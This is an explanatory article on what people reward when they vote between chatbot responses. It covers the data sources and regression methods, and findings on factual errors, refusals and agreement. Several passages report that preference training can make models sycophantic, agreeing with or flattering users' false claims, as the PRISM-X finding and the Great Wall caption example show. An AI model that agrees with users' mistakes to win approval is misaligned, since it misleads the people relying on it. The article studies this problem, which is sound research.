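# What people reward in chatbot conversations: errors, refusals, admitted limits and agreement

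## What a preference vote is and what it is used for

A preference vote records which of two or more chatbot responses to the same message a person chose. Suppose a user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and asks for a photo caption that says so. One response explains that nobody could see the wall from that distance and offers a caption without the claim. The other calls the claim a wonderful fact and writes the requested caption. The user votes for the second response.

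The vote records only that the user preferred the second response to the first. The user may have disliked the correction, found the second caption funnier, or wanted what they had asked for. They may also still believe the claim and so have thought the second response was the accurate one. Researchers call a property on which two responses can differ an attribute. Examples are containing an error, refusing, admitting a limit and agreeing with the user. A single pair usually differs on several attributes, so one vote cannot separate their effects. Researchers can partly separate them by using thousands of votes, because the attributes occur in different combinations from pair to pair.

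### Two uses for the same votes

Developers use votes to train models. They first train a reward model, which learns from the votes to score responses, and then train another model to produce responses that score highly. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained assistants at Anthropic this way in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. If most users voted like the one with the caption, a reward model would learn to score agreeing with the mistake above correcting it, and the next assistant would learn to agree.

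Votes are also used to rank models. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a public website of the same name that shows people answers from two models at a time and turns their votes into a leaderboard. On that leaderboard, the caption vote would count as a win for the model that got the fact wrong.

For either purpose, a large language model (LLM, the technology behind chatbots) can compare or score responses instead of a human voter. A model used this way is called an LLM judge.

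Asking people for their preferences is useful because they can often tell which answer they like better without being able to write down a rule for it. Bai and colleagues expected human feedback to be most useful for such intuitions. According to Chiang and colleagues, asking which answer is better is also more practical than asking for a grade, because strangers will not share one marking scheme but can each compare two texts.

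### Where the votes come from

Chatbot Arena opened in spring 2023 under LMSYS, a research collaboration between several universities. It moved to its own site in September 2024. LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) described the move as a step towards independence. The site was then renamed LMArena, and in January 2026 it became Arena. Research papers use all three names for the same source.

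A visitor to the site types any message they like, with no sample prompts to choose from. Two models answer side by side, and their names stay hidden until after the vote. The visitor can keep chatting until one model seems better, then presses one of four buttons. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) lists these as A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. Conversations averaged 1.3 turns in the data that Chiang and colleagues described, so most votes judge a first reply. Researchers who study why one answer wins often discard the "tie" and "both are bad" votes, although "both are bad" alone made up about 17% of the votes that Chen and colleagues examined.

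Anthropic's HH-RLHF came a year earlier (HH stands for helpful and harmless, RLHF for reinforcement learning from human feedback). Bai and colleagues hired crowdworkers to write the user's messages and, at every turn, choose the more helpful and honest of two responses. In separate sessions, the workers tried to provoke harmful output and chose the more *harmful* response, so the chosen response in that part of the data is the worse one. Anthropic told the workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check facts, and the workers often preferred responses with web links that did not work. At one stage, roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data. When Anthropic's researchers judged a sample of the same pairs, they agreed with the workers about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

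For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited more widely. They paid 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to hold three kinds of conversation: about anything, about something that reflected their values, and about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models, from a pool of 21, answered each opening message. Participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the researchers stored each rating as a number from 1 to 100, which participants did not see. The ratings can be converted into votes, with the higher-rated response winning, and also show the size of the gap. The researchers told the models to stay within 50 words, partly to stop length from driving the ratings.

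For Meta's Community Alignment dataset, paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose among four responses, some to preset prompts and some to prompts they wrote themselves (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). Unusually, one model wrote several of the responses together and was instructed to make them represent diverse values.

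The Reddit data, which Stanford published for training reward models, are pairs of comments on questions from 18 Reddit forums, with no chatbot involved. Reddit users voted on individual comments, not on pairs, so the winner of each pair has to be inferred. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, a 2026 paper that uses the data, explains that a comment wins if it was posted later than the other and still has the higher score. The timing matters because an older comment has had longer to gather upvotes.

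These sources differ in how closely they resemble a real user conversation, in which a person asks a chatbot their own question and judges the answers for their own purposes.

| Data | Size | Real user conversations? |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | About 240,000 votes by January 2024; over 3 million by 2025 | Yes. Visitors ask what they want and judge the replies themselves. |
| HH-RLHF | About 162,000 comparisons | No. The dialogues are live, but the workers play a user for pay. |
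| PRISM | 68,371 rated responses | Partly. Participants choose the topic, for pay, and two of the three conversation types steer them. |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 comparisons | Partly. Annotators write some prompts and receive others ready-made. |
| Reddit (Stanford Human Preferences) | 385,000 comparisons | No. The questions are real, but people wrote the answers and other readers scored them. |

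The later Arena total comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). On a strict reading, Arena is the only one of the five that qualifies. Its prompts probably reflect real use less accurately than its builders, Chiang and colleagues, believe. Visitors to a comparison site know they will be asked to vote, and some will be there to test the models with riddles or forbidden requests rather than to get something done.

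### Prompts, responses and judges

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, split the making of a preference dataset into three factors. With p for the prompt, A and B for the two responses and y for the choice, the probability of any one record is

Pr(p, A, B, y) = Pr(p) × Pr(A, B | p) × Pr(y | A, B, p).

In a preference vote, someone asks a question, some process produces two responses, and someone picks the one they prefer. A change in any of these can change the preference that an analysis finds.

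How often an attribute matters depends on the prompts. The caption example requires a user to state a view, and most don't. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, found a subjective stance in 388 of 5,240 Arena prompts and a mistake or bias in 401. They had balanced the sample across types of request, so the shares on the site itself will differ. PRISM's instructions steer people towards contested topics, where the model can side with the user or decline to take sides.

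The choice of responses also matters, though it is easier to overlook. Participants in both PRISM and Community Alignment were asked to have conversations about values, but Movva and colleagues found that the responses vary in different ways. In PRISM, which uses 21 different models, one response may discuss abortion while another declines to. In Community Alignment, the responses mostly share a style and differ in what they recommend or emphasise. PRISM is therefore better for studying preferences about refusals, since annotators in Community Alignment had less chance to express any such preference.

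If both responses in every pair have the same amount of an attribute, the votes give no information about whether people reward it. A vote is informative about an attribute only through the difference between the two responses. Here that difference is always zero, so any weight on the attribute, positive or negative, predicts the same votes. Suppose both captions in every pair repeat the claim about the Moon. Every winning response would agree with the user, but so would every losing one. Counting how often winners agree would suggest a strong taste for agreement, even though the data contain no evidence of one.

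Zhang and colleagues show that this happens in practice. They give the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith and others a secular one, but nobody can vote for the religious reply if the model never writes it. When they drew four responses from a model independently, as is usual, at least one leaned towards traditional values only 15% of the time, averaged across models. Asking a model to write four responses with diverse values raised that to 60%.

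They then tested how the shortage affects training. For each of PRISM's prompts, an LLM judge picked the response that leaned furthest towards a chosen value, and the researchers trained models on those picks. With PRISM's original responses, the fine-tuned models expressed the value more strongly than the untrained model at a rate close to chance. With deliberately varied responses from a single model, they did so roughly 70 to 90% of the time. The prompts and the judge were the same in both tests, so the difference must come from the responses. Human votes on the same responses would be noisier, because an LLM judge with one fixed criterion is much more consistent than a crowd.

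The last factor is who judges, and under what instructions. Chen and colleagues come closest to isolating it, because they followed votes on pairs of models that did not change between May 2023 and August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose over time for the same voter, as far as a network address can identify one, and controlling for the kind of prompt did not remove the rise. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. People had become harder to please but still preferred the same models, which supports collecting comparisons instead of grades. The weight of each attribute may still have changed, because the log contains no prompts or answers, and errors and refusals could have become more or less important without changing the ranking.

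Preferences differ across datasets. Movva and colleagues found that HH-RLHF's crowdworkers preferred responses that deflect unethical requests, while the strongest preference on Arena was against refusals. Flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. The datasets differ in their prompts and responses as well as in the people judging them, so the people alone may not explain these results. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the protocol may also play a part, since an Arena visitor may pick whatever they personally like, while a Community Alignment annotator may take the task as a judgement about values. This is plausible but untested, because nobody has run all the protocols on the same pairs of responses.

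### The finding that set the question

In 2024 Li and colleagues analysed Arena votes by attribute and compared them with the choices of LLM judges. They reported that people are less sensitive to errors than an advanced LLM is, clearly dislike it when a model admits its limits, and favour responses that support their own stance. People with these preferences would reward a confident, agreeable assistant that is sometimes wrong, which is a concern for anyone who trains on their votes.

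Work from 2025 and 2026 has qualified that picture. Given the conflicts that Movva and colleagues found, a result from Arena can't be assumed to hold elsewhere until someone repeats it there. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a weak preference for agreement in three of the datasets, often largest where the user was right and agreement was the proper response. However, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that models fine-tuned on PRISM's ratings became more sycophantic, meaning readier to agree with or flatter users where they should have corrected them. PRISM was not among the three datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked for agreement, so the two results don't contradict each other, but a weak preference in the votes doesn't guarantee a weak effect on the model.

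## Estimating how much each attribute counts

Researchers estimate how strong each preference is by describing how the two responses in each pair differ on each attribute, then finding the weights that best predict which response won. Li and colleagues wrote their list of attributes in advance, while Movva and colleagues used an algorithm to find them. The two designs miss different things, and their results are on different scales.

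### Describing each pair

Li and colleagues took their votes from a public release of Arena conversations. They removed ties, "both are bad" votes and conversations longer than one turn, then sampled 5,240 pairs by type of request, which they call the scenario. They drew 400 pairs from each of eight scenarios, such as code, advice and creative writing, 820 each from knowledge questions and a miscellaneous group, and 400 from unsafe requests.

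The researchers compared the responses on 29 attributes. Twenty-one can apply to any response, including length, friendliness, clarity and admitting limits. Five apply only to certain prompts, such as supporting the user's stance. The last three are the numbers of minor, moderate and severe errors.

GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, did nearly all the labelling. It read both responses together and scored each from 0 to 3 on most attributes. It did not see the user's message when scoring most of the general attributes, because including the message had interfered with the ratings. To find errors, it first stated whether it could reliably check the content, then listed the errors in each response, using its own answer as a reference.

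The researchers compared the two responses on each attribute, recording +1 if response A had the higher rating, −1 if B did, and 0 if they tied. For errors, the response with fewer counted as the higher-rated one. A difference in length counted only if the shorter response had under 70% as many words as the longer one.

If the correction is response A in the example of the two Great Wall captions, the pair would get +1 for severe errors, +1 for correcting the user's mistake and −1 for supporting the user's stance. The codes don't record the size of a difference, so comparing a response that has no severe errors with one that has five gives the same code as comparing it with one that has a single severe error.

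### From codes to weights

Li and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for predicting a choice between two options:

Pr(A wins) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₉φ₂₉), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Each φ is the code for one attribute, and each α is that attribute's weight. The sigmoid function σ turns the sum into a probability. If the two responses are equal on every attribute, the sum is 0 and each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A positive sum means A is more likely to be preferred.

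The weights are hard to interpret directly, so the researchers report σ(α) for each attribute, which they call the degree of preference. This is the chance that a response wins if it is ahead on that attribute and tied on the other 28. A value above 50% indicates that people like the attribute, and a value below 50% that they dislike it.

For having fewer severe errors, the human voters' degree of preference was 62.86%, averaged across scenarios. Reversing the sigmoid gives the weight: ln(0.6286 / 0.3714) ≈ 0.53. (This is approximate, because the average of several sigmoids is not the sigmoid of the average.)

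Now suppose that response A has fewer severe errors, but response B is longer, better formatted, friendlier and more persuasive. We give each of these style advantages an invented weight of 0.2, so any one of them alone would give B only a 55% chance of being preferred.

| B's advantages in style | Sum for A | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 63% |
| One | 0.33 | 58% |
| Two | 0.13 | 53% |
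| Three | −0.07 | 48% |
| Four | −0.27 | 43% |

The less accurate response becomes the favourite when it has three small advantages, even though accuracy has by far the largest single weight. This matters for training because style is often easier to change than accuracy, so a model can gain votes through formatting and friendliness without becoming more accurate.

### Why small samples drift towards 50%

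A scenario with 400 pairs is a small sample for 29 weights. Some attributes will seem to matter by luck. Li and colleagues dealt with this by using a Bayesian version of the regression, which starts from a prior, a stated belief about each weight before any votes come in, and revises it in light of the data. Their prior was a Laplace distribution centred on zero with a scale of 0.1:

p(α) = 5e^(−10|α|)

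This sceptical starting point puts 90% of the probability on a degree of preference between about 44% and 56%, and only about 1 in 200 on a weight at least as far from zero as 0.53. The votes must therefore have contained strong evidence that severe errors matter. To choose the scale, the researchers fitted the model ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the data each time, and checked the fits against the omitted votes. The final weights are averages over the ten fits.

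The prior pulls every weight towards zero, most strongly where data are scarce. Suppose an attribute differs in only 40 pairs, and the response with more of it wins 28 of them (70%). A model with only that attribute and this prior gives a degree of preference of about 54%. If the response with more of it wins 280 of 400 pairs, also 70%, the estimate is about 68%.

So an estimate near 50% can mean that voters don't care about the attribute, or that the sample had too few relevant pairs. The second is a real possibility for attributes that apply only to some prompts. For example, the 401 prompts with a mistake or bias average only 36 for each of the 11 scenarios, and the responses won't have differed in all of those. Li and colleagues also fitted a separate model to all 401 prompts, which is better for detecting a preference about corrections.

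### Letting an algorithm find the attributes

A list of attributes written in advance can only produce weights for the attributes on it. Movva and colleagues instead started with the text of the responses. They used an embedding model to convert each response into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning, then subtracted response B's numbers from response A's. The resulting numbers represent how the two responses differ, but people can't interpret them directly.

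To make it readable, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that compresses its input into a short code and then approximately rebuilds the input from that code. The code had 32 numbers, called features, of which only about four on average could be non-zero for any pair. Under that restriction, the best way to rebuild many pairs is to use each feature for a recurring difference, such as one response using emojis when the other doesn't.

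A language model then read five pairs with a high value on a feature and described what set the responses apart. The researchers generated several descriptions this way and tested each on 300 other pairs by having a second language model, working from the description alone, judge which response fitted it better. The researchers kept a description only if its judgements correlated with the feature's actual values.

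The last step is another logistic regression, run separately for each feature:

Pr(A wins) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the value of the feature, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α is now a constant. The researchers convert β into a change in win rate. This change is A's win rate under the model when A has more of the feature than B, minus its win rate when A has less, at the same difference in length.

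The features capture much, but not all, of what makes votes predictable. Predictions from the features scored 0.672 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A reward model that could use anything in the text scored 0.766. Movva and colleagues also compared the features with explanations written by some of the Community Alignment annotators, which the method had not used. In 60% of cases the explanation matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for features picked at random from the inactive ones.

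This approach provides little information about how much errors count. The researchers filtered out questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026), which applied the same technique to human and LLM judges, explains why. The choice on such questions depends mainly on which answer is right, and the technique is unlikely to detect that. An embedding model represents a correct sum and an incorrect one in much the same way. Estimating how much errors count therefore requires labelling them.

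Agreement with the user may also be hard to detect this way, because the embeddings cover only the responses, not the prompts. Agreement is easy to detect in a response that starts "You're right", but it may not be in one that builds on the user's false claim without comment. Adding the prompt didn't consistently improve the predictions of Movva and colleagues, which suggests that leaving it out matters little for votes in general. The result is weaker evidence about the minority of prompts in which the user takes a stance.

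*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes another method that works without a list, in which a language model looks at individual pairs and proposes principles that would explain the choices. Movva and colleagues compared the top ten results from this method and their own on each of five datasets. Of their 50 features, 43 were statistically significant predictors of votes, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. None of the principles covered Arena voters' preference for unsafe responses. When the researchers put both sets into one regression, 34 features and 21 principles remained significant, so each method had found things the other had not.

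### Four measures that look alike

Two further measures are frequencies rather than regression estimates. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) trained a classifier to recognise refusals in nearly 50,000 Arena comparisons and reported how often refusing responses won. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model score how far each response agreed with the user, from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation), and counted how often the winner had the higher score.

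| Measure | What the number means | Value if voters don't care | What it holds equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of preference (Li and colleagues) | Chance that a response wins if it is ahead on this attribute only | 50% | The other 28 attributes |
| Raw win rate (Pasch) | Share of all comparisons, ties included, that one kind of response wins | The win rate of other responses | Nothing |
| Change in win rate (Movva and colleagues; Wedgwood and colleagues) | Predicted win rate with more of the attribute than the rival, minus predicted win rate with less | 0 points | Length; in the second paper, the other features too |
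| Agreement margin (Bhattacharjee and colleagues) | Share of pairs in which the winner agrees more with the user, minus share in which it agrees less | 0 points | Nothing |

The same preference can look twice as large on one measure as on another. All else equal, a response with fewer severe errors wins 62.86% of the time, about 13 points above an even chance. The response with more severe errors wins the other 37.14%, so the difference between the two win rates is about 26 points.

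Ties also make win rates harder to interpret. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, summarises Pasch's result as a fall in win rate from 36% to 8% when a model refuses on ethical grounds. The starting rate is below 50% because a tie counts as a win for neither side. Some of the lost wins may have become ties or "both are bad" votes rather than losses, but readers can't tell how many from the win rate alone.

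In the agreement margin, a tie is a pair in which both responses agree with the user equally. Ties shrink the margin however strong the preference is. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a margin of 10.6 points in HH-RLHF and 8.6 in Arena, and the difference comes almost entirely from ties, which made up 40% of the HH-RLHF pairs and 52% of the Arena pairs. Among the remaining pairs, the more agreeable response won 59% of the time in both datasets, so the larger margin is little evidence that the HH-RLHF crowdworkers liked agreement more than the Arena voters did.

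### What "all else equal" leaves out

Conversions like these only fix the arithmetic. The measures also hold different things equal, and this affects what they can show.

Some attributes nearly always occur together. For example, longer responses tend to contain more information and more formatting. If length and information always increased together, it would be impossible to tell from the votes which of the two people like, and the regression might split the effect between them differently in each sample. Averaging over ten fits reduces this variation but doesn't make the split more accurate.

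Holding an attribute equal can also remove part of the effect a researcher wants to measure. A refusal is usually short and uninformative because it is a refusal. If an analysis holds length and information equal, it estimates how people would vote on a refusal that was as long and informative as an answer, and such refusals are rare. A developer who wants to know how many votes a chatbot loses by refusing should want the whole effect, including the missing information. Someone studying whether people resent the refusal itself should want the controlled estimate. The same choice arises with style control, the Arena leaderboard's adjustment for length and formatting.

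Li and colleagues did not include refusing among their 29 attributes. Their definition of admitting limits includes statements such as "I cannot do something", so many refusals would count under it. Refusing a harmful request would also rate as more harmless than complying. The weights for admitting limits and harmlessness therefore probably include some of the voters' dislike of refusals.

The regressions of Movva and colleagues are more exposed to this problem because each controls only for length. The researchers did check one important case, whether Arena voters' dislike of responses that avoided sexual content was simply a dislike of refusals. The effect remained when they added refusal as a control, and when they dropped every pair that contained an explicit refusal.

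Finally, Li and colleagues' formula adds effects together, so supporting the user's stance counts the same whether the user is right or wrong. They acknowledge that this may miss interactions between attributes. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) shows a large interaction in the training data it examines. When only one of two responses endorsed a premise, that response was chosen 87.3% of the time if the premise was true and 10.6% of the time if it was false.

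An analysis that didn't separate true premises from false ones would mostly measure how often users are right. If four in five premises were true, the endorsing response would win 72% of the time, which would look like a strong preference for agreement. If half were true, it would win 49% of the time, and there would appear to be no such preference.

### Labelling mistakes

Four of the authors checked GPT-4-Turbo's labels on 50 pairs. They agreed with 93.1% of its ratings for general attributes and 85.1% of the individual errors it had detected. They disputed at least one detected error in 25% of responses and found that GPT-4-Turbo had missed at least one error in 10%.

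The check covered too few responses to show much about attributes that depend on the prompt, with six for supporting the user's stance and four for correcting a mistake. High agreement is also easy to reach on a rare attribute. The average rating for admitting limits was 0.17 out of 3, so a labeller who always answered 0 would have been right most of the time. The authors also judged GPT-4-Turbo's ratings instead of rating the responses independently, which makes agreement more likely.

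Random coding mistakes make voters look more indifferent than they are. If people prefer an attribute 70% of the time but 15% of the codes have the wrong sign, the data will show a preference of only 64%. Mistakes that follow a pattern can bias an estimate in either direction.

GPT-4-Turbo's factual mistakes could skew the comparison between people and machines, because it both labelled the errors and was one of the judges whose preferences Li and colleagues compared with those of human voters. When it is wrong about a fact, it will label a true statement as an error and probably vote against that statement too, while a human voter who knows better won't. Each such case makes the model look more sensitive to errors and people less so. The researchers excluded content that GPT-4-Turbo marked as impossible to check, but this doesn't remove its confident mistakes.

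Labellers can disagree about even a fairly clear-cut attribute. Kireyev had two models label refusals, and they agreed on 89% of responses. The easiest way to check whether such disagreements affect the results is to repeat the analysis with another labeller. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did so with two, and the direction of their overall results stayed the same.

### Averages over requests and people

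Li and colleagues fitted a separate model for each scenario because preferences varied so much between them. An average across scenarios, such as 62.86%, hides some of that variation. It also weights every scenario equally, although people on Arena ask knowledge questions far more often than they ask for advice. For a developer of a coding assistant, the estimate for code is more useful than the average.

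The analysis also treats all human voters as a single judge. If half the voters love jokes and the other half hate them, the weight on jokes will be close to zero. Community Alignment records who cast each vote, so Movva and colleagues could estimate each person's preferences. Overall, annotators strongly preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

Disagreement and carelessness shrink the weights on every attribute, which makes it harder to compare judges. The fitted models reproduced 78% of the human votes and 87% of GPT-4-Turbo's choices. If people have a lower weight on errors than an LLM does, part of the gap may therefore come from inconsistent votes rather than from people caring less about errors. It is safer to compare weights within one judge, for example by asking whether people care more about severe errors than about length.

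### Correlation and cause

In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower than their rivals, after controlling for length. Annotators probably rejected these responses for being irrelevant, because when Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability usually had little to do with the question. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

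The researchers say that their features may not be what causes people's choices, and that a model can learn a pattern whether or not it is causal. A reward model trained on these votes could penalise discussion of sustainability even for users who ask about it. Developers can therefore treat the correlation as a warning about what training might do, but it doesn't show what people value.

Refusals raise the same issue, because prompts that lead to a refusal are unlike other prompts. The rival model may refuse as well, and the visitor may have come to test what the models will say. Kireyev points out that Pasch's comparison does not adjust for this. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) try to account for it by modelling both which prompts users choose to write and which response they pick.

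In *RAW*, Kireyev uses the randomness in how chatbots generate text. Given nearly identical prompts, the same model will sometimes refuse and sometimes answer. Kireyev matched such conversations in two public chat logs and compared how often the user sent another message after a refusal and after an answer. Since the model and the request are nearly the same in both cases, the refusal is the most likely cause of any difference. But a small change in wording could affect both whether the model refuses and whether the user continues. The method also measures whether people continue, not how they vote, so it can't be used to correct Pasch's figures.

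The most direct test is to change the responses and see whether the votes change. Li and colleagues tried this on a small scale, instructing four models to write responses with either the three most preferred attributes for the scenario or the three least preferred. Two of the authors then compared the results with a fixed set of reference answers on 80 prompts. Adding the most preferred attributes raised win rates by 0 to 3.75 points, at most three prompts out of 80, while adding the least preferred lowered them by 2.5 to 20 points. Disliked attributes do seem to put people off, at least when a model is told to display them. The evidence that preferred attributes win votes is much weaker, and two authors' judgments are a poor guide to how the Arena public would vote.

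## Measuring the weight of factual errors

Voters punish wrong answers mainly when the errors are severe. Li and colleagues fitted a regression to Arena votes with separate weights for minor, moderate and severe errors. The table shows a response's chance of winning, averaged across scenarios, when it has fewer errors of one severity than its rival and ties with it on every other attribute.

| Fewer errors of this severity | Human voters | GPT-4-Turbo | Highest of the other 31 LLM judges |
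|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 62.86% | 76.19% | 65.27% |
| Moderate | 52.45% | 58.00% | 55.67% |
| Minor | 49.01% | 50.11% | 50.54% |

Minor errors made no real difference to which response people preferred. Having fewer moderate errors raised a response's chance of being preferred from 50% to about 52.5%, and having fewer severe errors raised it to about 63%, or odds of 1.7 to 1. GPT-4-Turbo favoured the response with fewer severe errors more strongly, by 3.2 to 1.

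On these figures, people are less sensitive to errors than GPT-4-Turbo, but that doesn't mean they put style above accuracy. Of 29 attributes, having fewer severe errors was among the three that people liked most in eight of the 11 scenarios, and among GPT-4-Turbo's top three in all 11.

### What counted as an error

GPT-4-Turbo labelled the errors according to written definitions. A severe error makes the response totally wrong, a moderate one affects its overall correctness, and a minor one affects it slightly or not at all. The instructions covered false facts, faulty arithmetic, broken code and contradictions of the user's message. The weights combine all four types, so they don't measure the effect of factual errors alone.

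In one example that Li and colleagues publish in full, different types of error occur together. A user asked for a day's itinerary in Paris with vegan meals and no museums. The response the user voted for had one moderate error, a restaurant that isn't known as vegan. The losing response had one severe error, four moderate ones and one minor one. It included a museum, which the user could object to without knowing anything about Paris. It also wrongly described two restaurants as vegan bakeries, and GPT-4-Turbo labelled one of these mistakes severe and the other moderate. The minor error was giving a year for the trip when the user had named only the day.

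If GPT-4-Turbo often drew the line between severe and moderate errors this loosely, the two weights in the table are closer together than they should be. The museum visit also counts as both an error and a failure to satisfy the user's constraints, which is a separate attribute in the regression. The regression divides any votes lost to this mistake between the two attributes, so the error weights may understate the total effect of such mistakes.

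The definition of a contradiction could also distort the results, because it applies whether or not the user's information is accurate. Read literally, it means the correct caption about the Great Wall would count as an error because it contradicts the user. Anyone who voted for such a correction would then seem to be rewarding a mistake.

The weight on minor errors is near zero partly because few were found. GPT-4-Turbo, which was instructed not to nitpick, found an average of 0.23 minor errors per response, compared with 0.61 moderate and 0.59 severe ones. With few pairs to learn from, the regression keeps the weight close to zero. Moderate errors were as common as severe ones, though, so scarcity can't explain their low weight. People either penalised them much less than severe errors or didn't notice them.

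### When the labeller is also a judge

The gap between people and GPT-4-Turbo is harder to interpret because GPT-4-Turbo produced both the error labels and one set of votes, which favours it in the comparison. Even a person who voted only on accuracy would fall short of 100% if they sometimes disagreed with GPT-4-Turbo about the facts.

GPT-4-Turbo uses its own answer as a reference, which adds to the problem. A response that makes the same mistake as that answer would probably not get the label, and GPT-4-Turbo would probably also vote for it.

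A rough calculation shows how much of the gap mislabelling could explain. Suppose that a share f of the codes for severe errors have the wrong sign, and that people's true preference for the response with fewer severe errors is p. The observed preference is then

(1 − f)p + f(1 − p).

If the labels are wrong about which response has fewer errors in 15% of pairs, people's observed 62.86% preference for the response with fewer errors implies a true preference of about 68%. The labels would have to be wrong in about 25% of pairs for people to match GPT-4-Turbo's 76%. When Li and colleagues checked the labels, they disputed about 15% of the individual errors. A disputed error doesn't always change which response has fewer, so this isn't the share of mislabelled pairs, but it suggests that mislabelling explains only part of the gap. The calculation also assumes that GPT-4-Turbo's 76% is accurate,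 though the shared labels probably inflate it.

The other 31 LLM judges, like people, voted on pairs that GPT-4-Turbo had labelled. The best of them scored 65.27% for severe errors, only 2.4 points higher than people. We would expect this if much of GPT-4-Turbo's lead came from agreeing with its own labels. However, GPT-4-Turbo was also the most capable model in the group, which otherwise consisted of GPT-3.5-Turbo and 30 open models, so it may have been better at spotting mistakes. Separating the two explanations would require a second set of labels.

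It is therefore reasonable to conclude that severe errors lose votes and that 63% is probably an underestimate of the effect. The 13-point gap between people and GPT-4-Turbo is much less certain.

### Not noticed or not minded

Even a perfectly measured weight would leave open why it isn't larger. Voters may not notice most errors, or they may notice them and prefer the response anyway. Let n be the share of voters who notice that one response is less accurate, and q the chance that a voter who notices picks the more accurate one. If the rest split evenly, the more accurate response wins with probability

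w = nq + (1 − n)/2.

The human figure for severe errors, w = 62.86%, fits very different values of n and q:

| Share who notice (n) | Chance that they pick the more accurate response (q) |
|---|---|
| 26% | 100% |
| 50% | 76% |
| 100% | 63% |

In the top row, people care only about accuracy, but three-quarters of them miss the error. In the bottom row, everyone sees the error, but more than a third still vote for the worse response. Giving voters sources or more time would help in the first case but not in the second, where a developer would have to decide whether to overrule what users want.

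People's stated preferences suggest that they do mind factual errors. PRISM's 1,500 participants were asked to describe, in two to five sentences, how an AI should always behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted the replies by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness came up in 49%, and nobody asked for untruthfulness. The next most common value, a mixture of helpfulness and friendliness, came up in 23%. The replies were quick and averaged 40 words, so people who didn't mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted.

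Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale then fact-checked a random 50 of the participants' conversations, spending up to 30 minutes on each claim. Most weren't about facts. Twelve responses made factual claims, and nine of these contained at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a number that was slightly off or an invented book attributed to a real author. In two cases the user picked the option with the most mistakes.

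Two cases show that this can happen, but not how often. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale don't compare these cases with the number of users who picked the most accurate option, and with only 12 responses, the true share containing errors could be from about 43% to 95%. The kind of error is more informative, because a reader can't tell an invented title from a real one without looking it up. A vote for a response that contains an invented title is therefore weak evidence of whether the reader values the truth.

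Two other conversations in the sample show how much users differ. One user was an expert on Italian comics and kept testing the model until they caught it making something up. Another asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and dismissed the accurate replies as propaganda. Neither explanation fits this second user, who cared about the truth but was wrong about which claims were false. Participants also had different ideas of truthfulness. Some wanted expert consensus, while others asked for unpopular views or an end to "political correctness", which makes such votes more likely. These votes can lower the measured weight of errors even though the voters believe they are penalizing errors.

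### Before and after people learn the truth

The clearest evidence comes from *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which researchers told participants whether a chatbot's answer was right. The 5,151 participants were American adults who used generative AI at least once a month. Each studied one screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. In the screenshot, the chatbot correctly or incorrectly answered a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug.

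The errors weren't trivial. The wrong plant advice was to water every day, although the soil should dry out between waterings. The wrong physics answer multiplied force by mass instead of dividing force by mass. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high.

Participants rated the chatbot's correct answers only slightly more accurate than its incorrect ones, with averages of 3.78 and 3.63 on a scale from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). The next screen revealed whether the chatbot had been right, and participants rated it again. Warren and colleagues report the change in trust for participants who had also seen an indicator of the chatbot's confidence. This group had given correct answers an average accuracy rating of 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62. After the reveal, their trust fell by 1.42 points if the answer was wrong and rose by 0.45 if it was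 right.

To compare these results with votes, we can estimate how often a randomly chosen rating of a correct answer would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of an incorrect one. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the effect sizes for trust imply about 52% before the reveal and 91% after it, so almost all of the penalty for being wrong appeared only once people knew the answer was wrong.

This supports the view that people mind errors but fail to notice them, with two reservations. The question after the reveal began by reminding participants whether the response was correct, which invited them to change their rating, so the 91% is probably higher than it would be among voters who found the error themselves. Participants also saw only one answer, in a screenshot. An Arena voter who sees one model give an acceleration of 2 and another give 8 knows that at least one is wrong, so errors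 should be easier to notice there.

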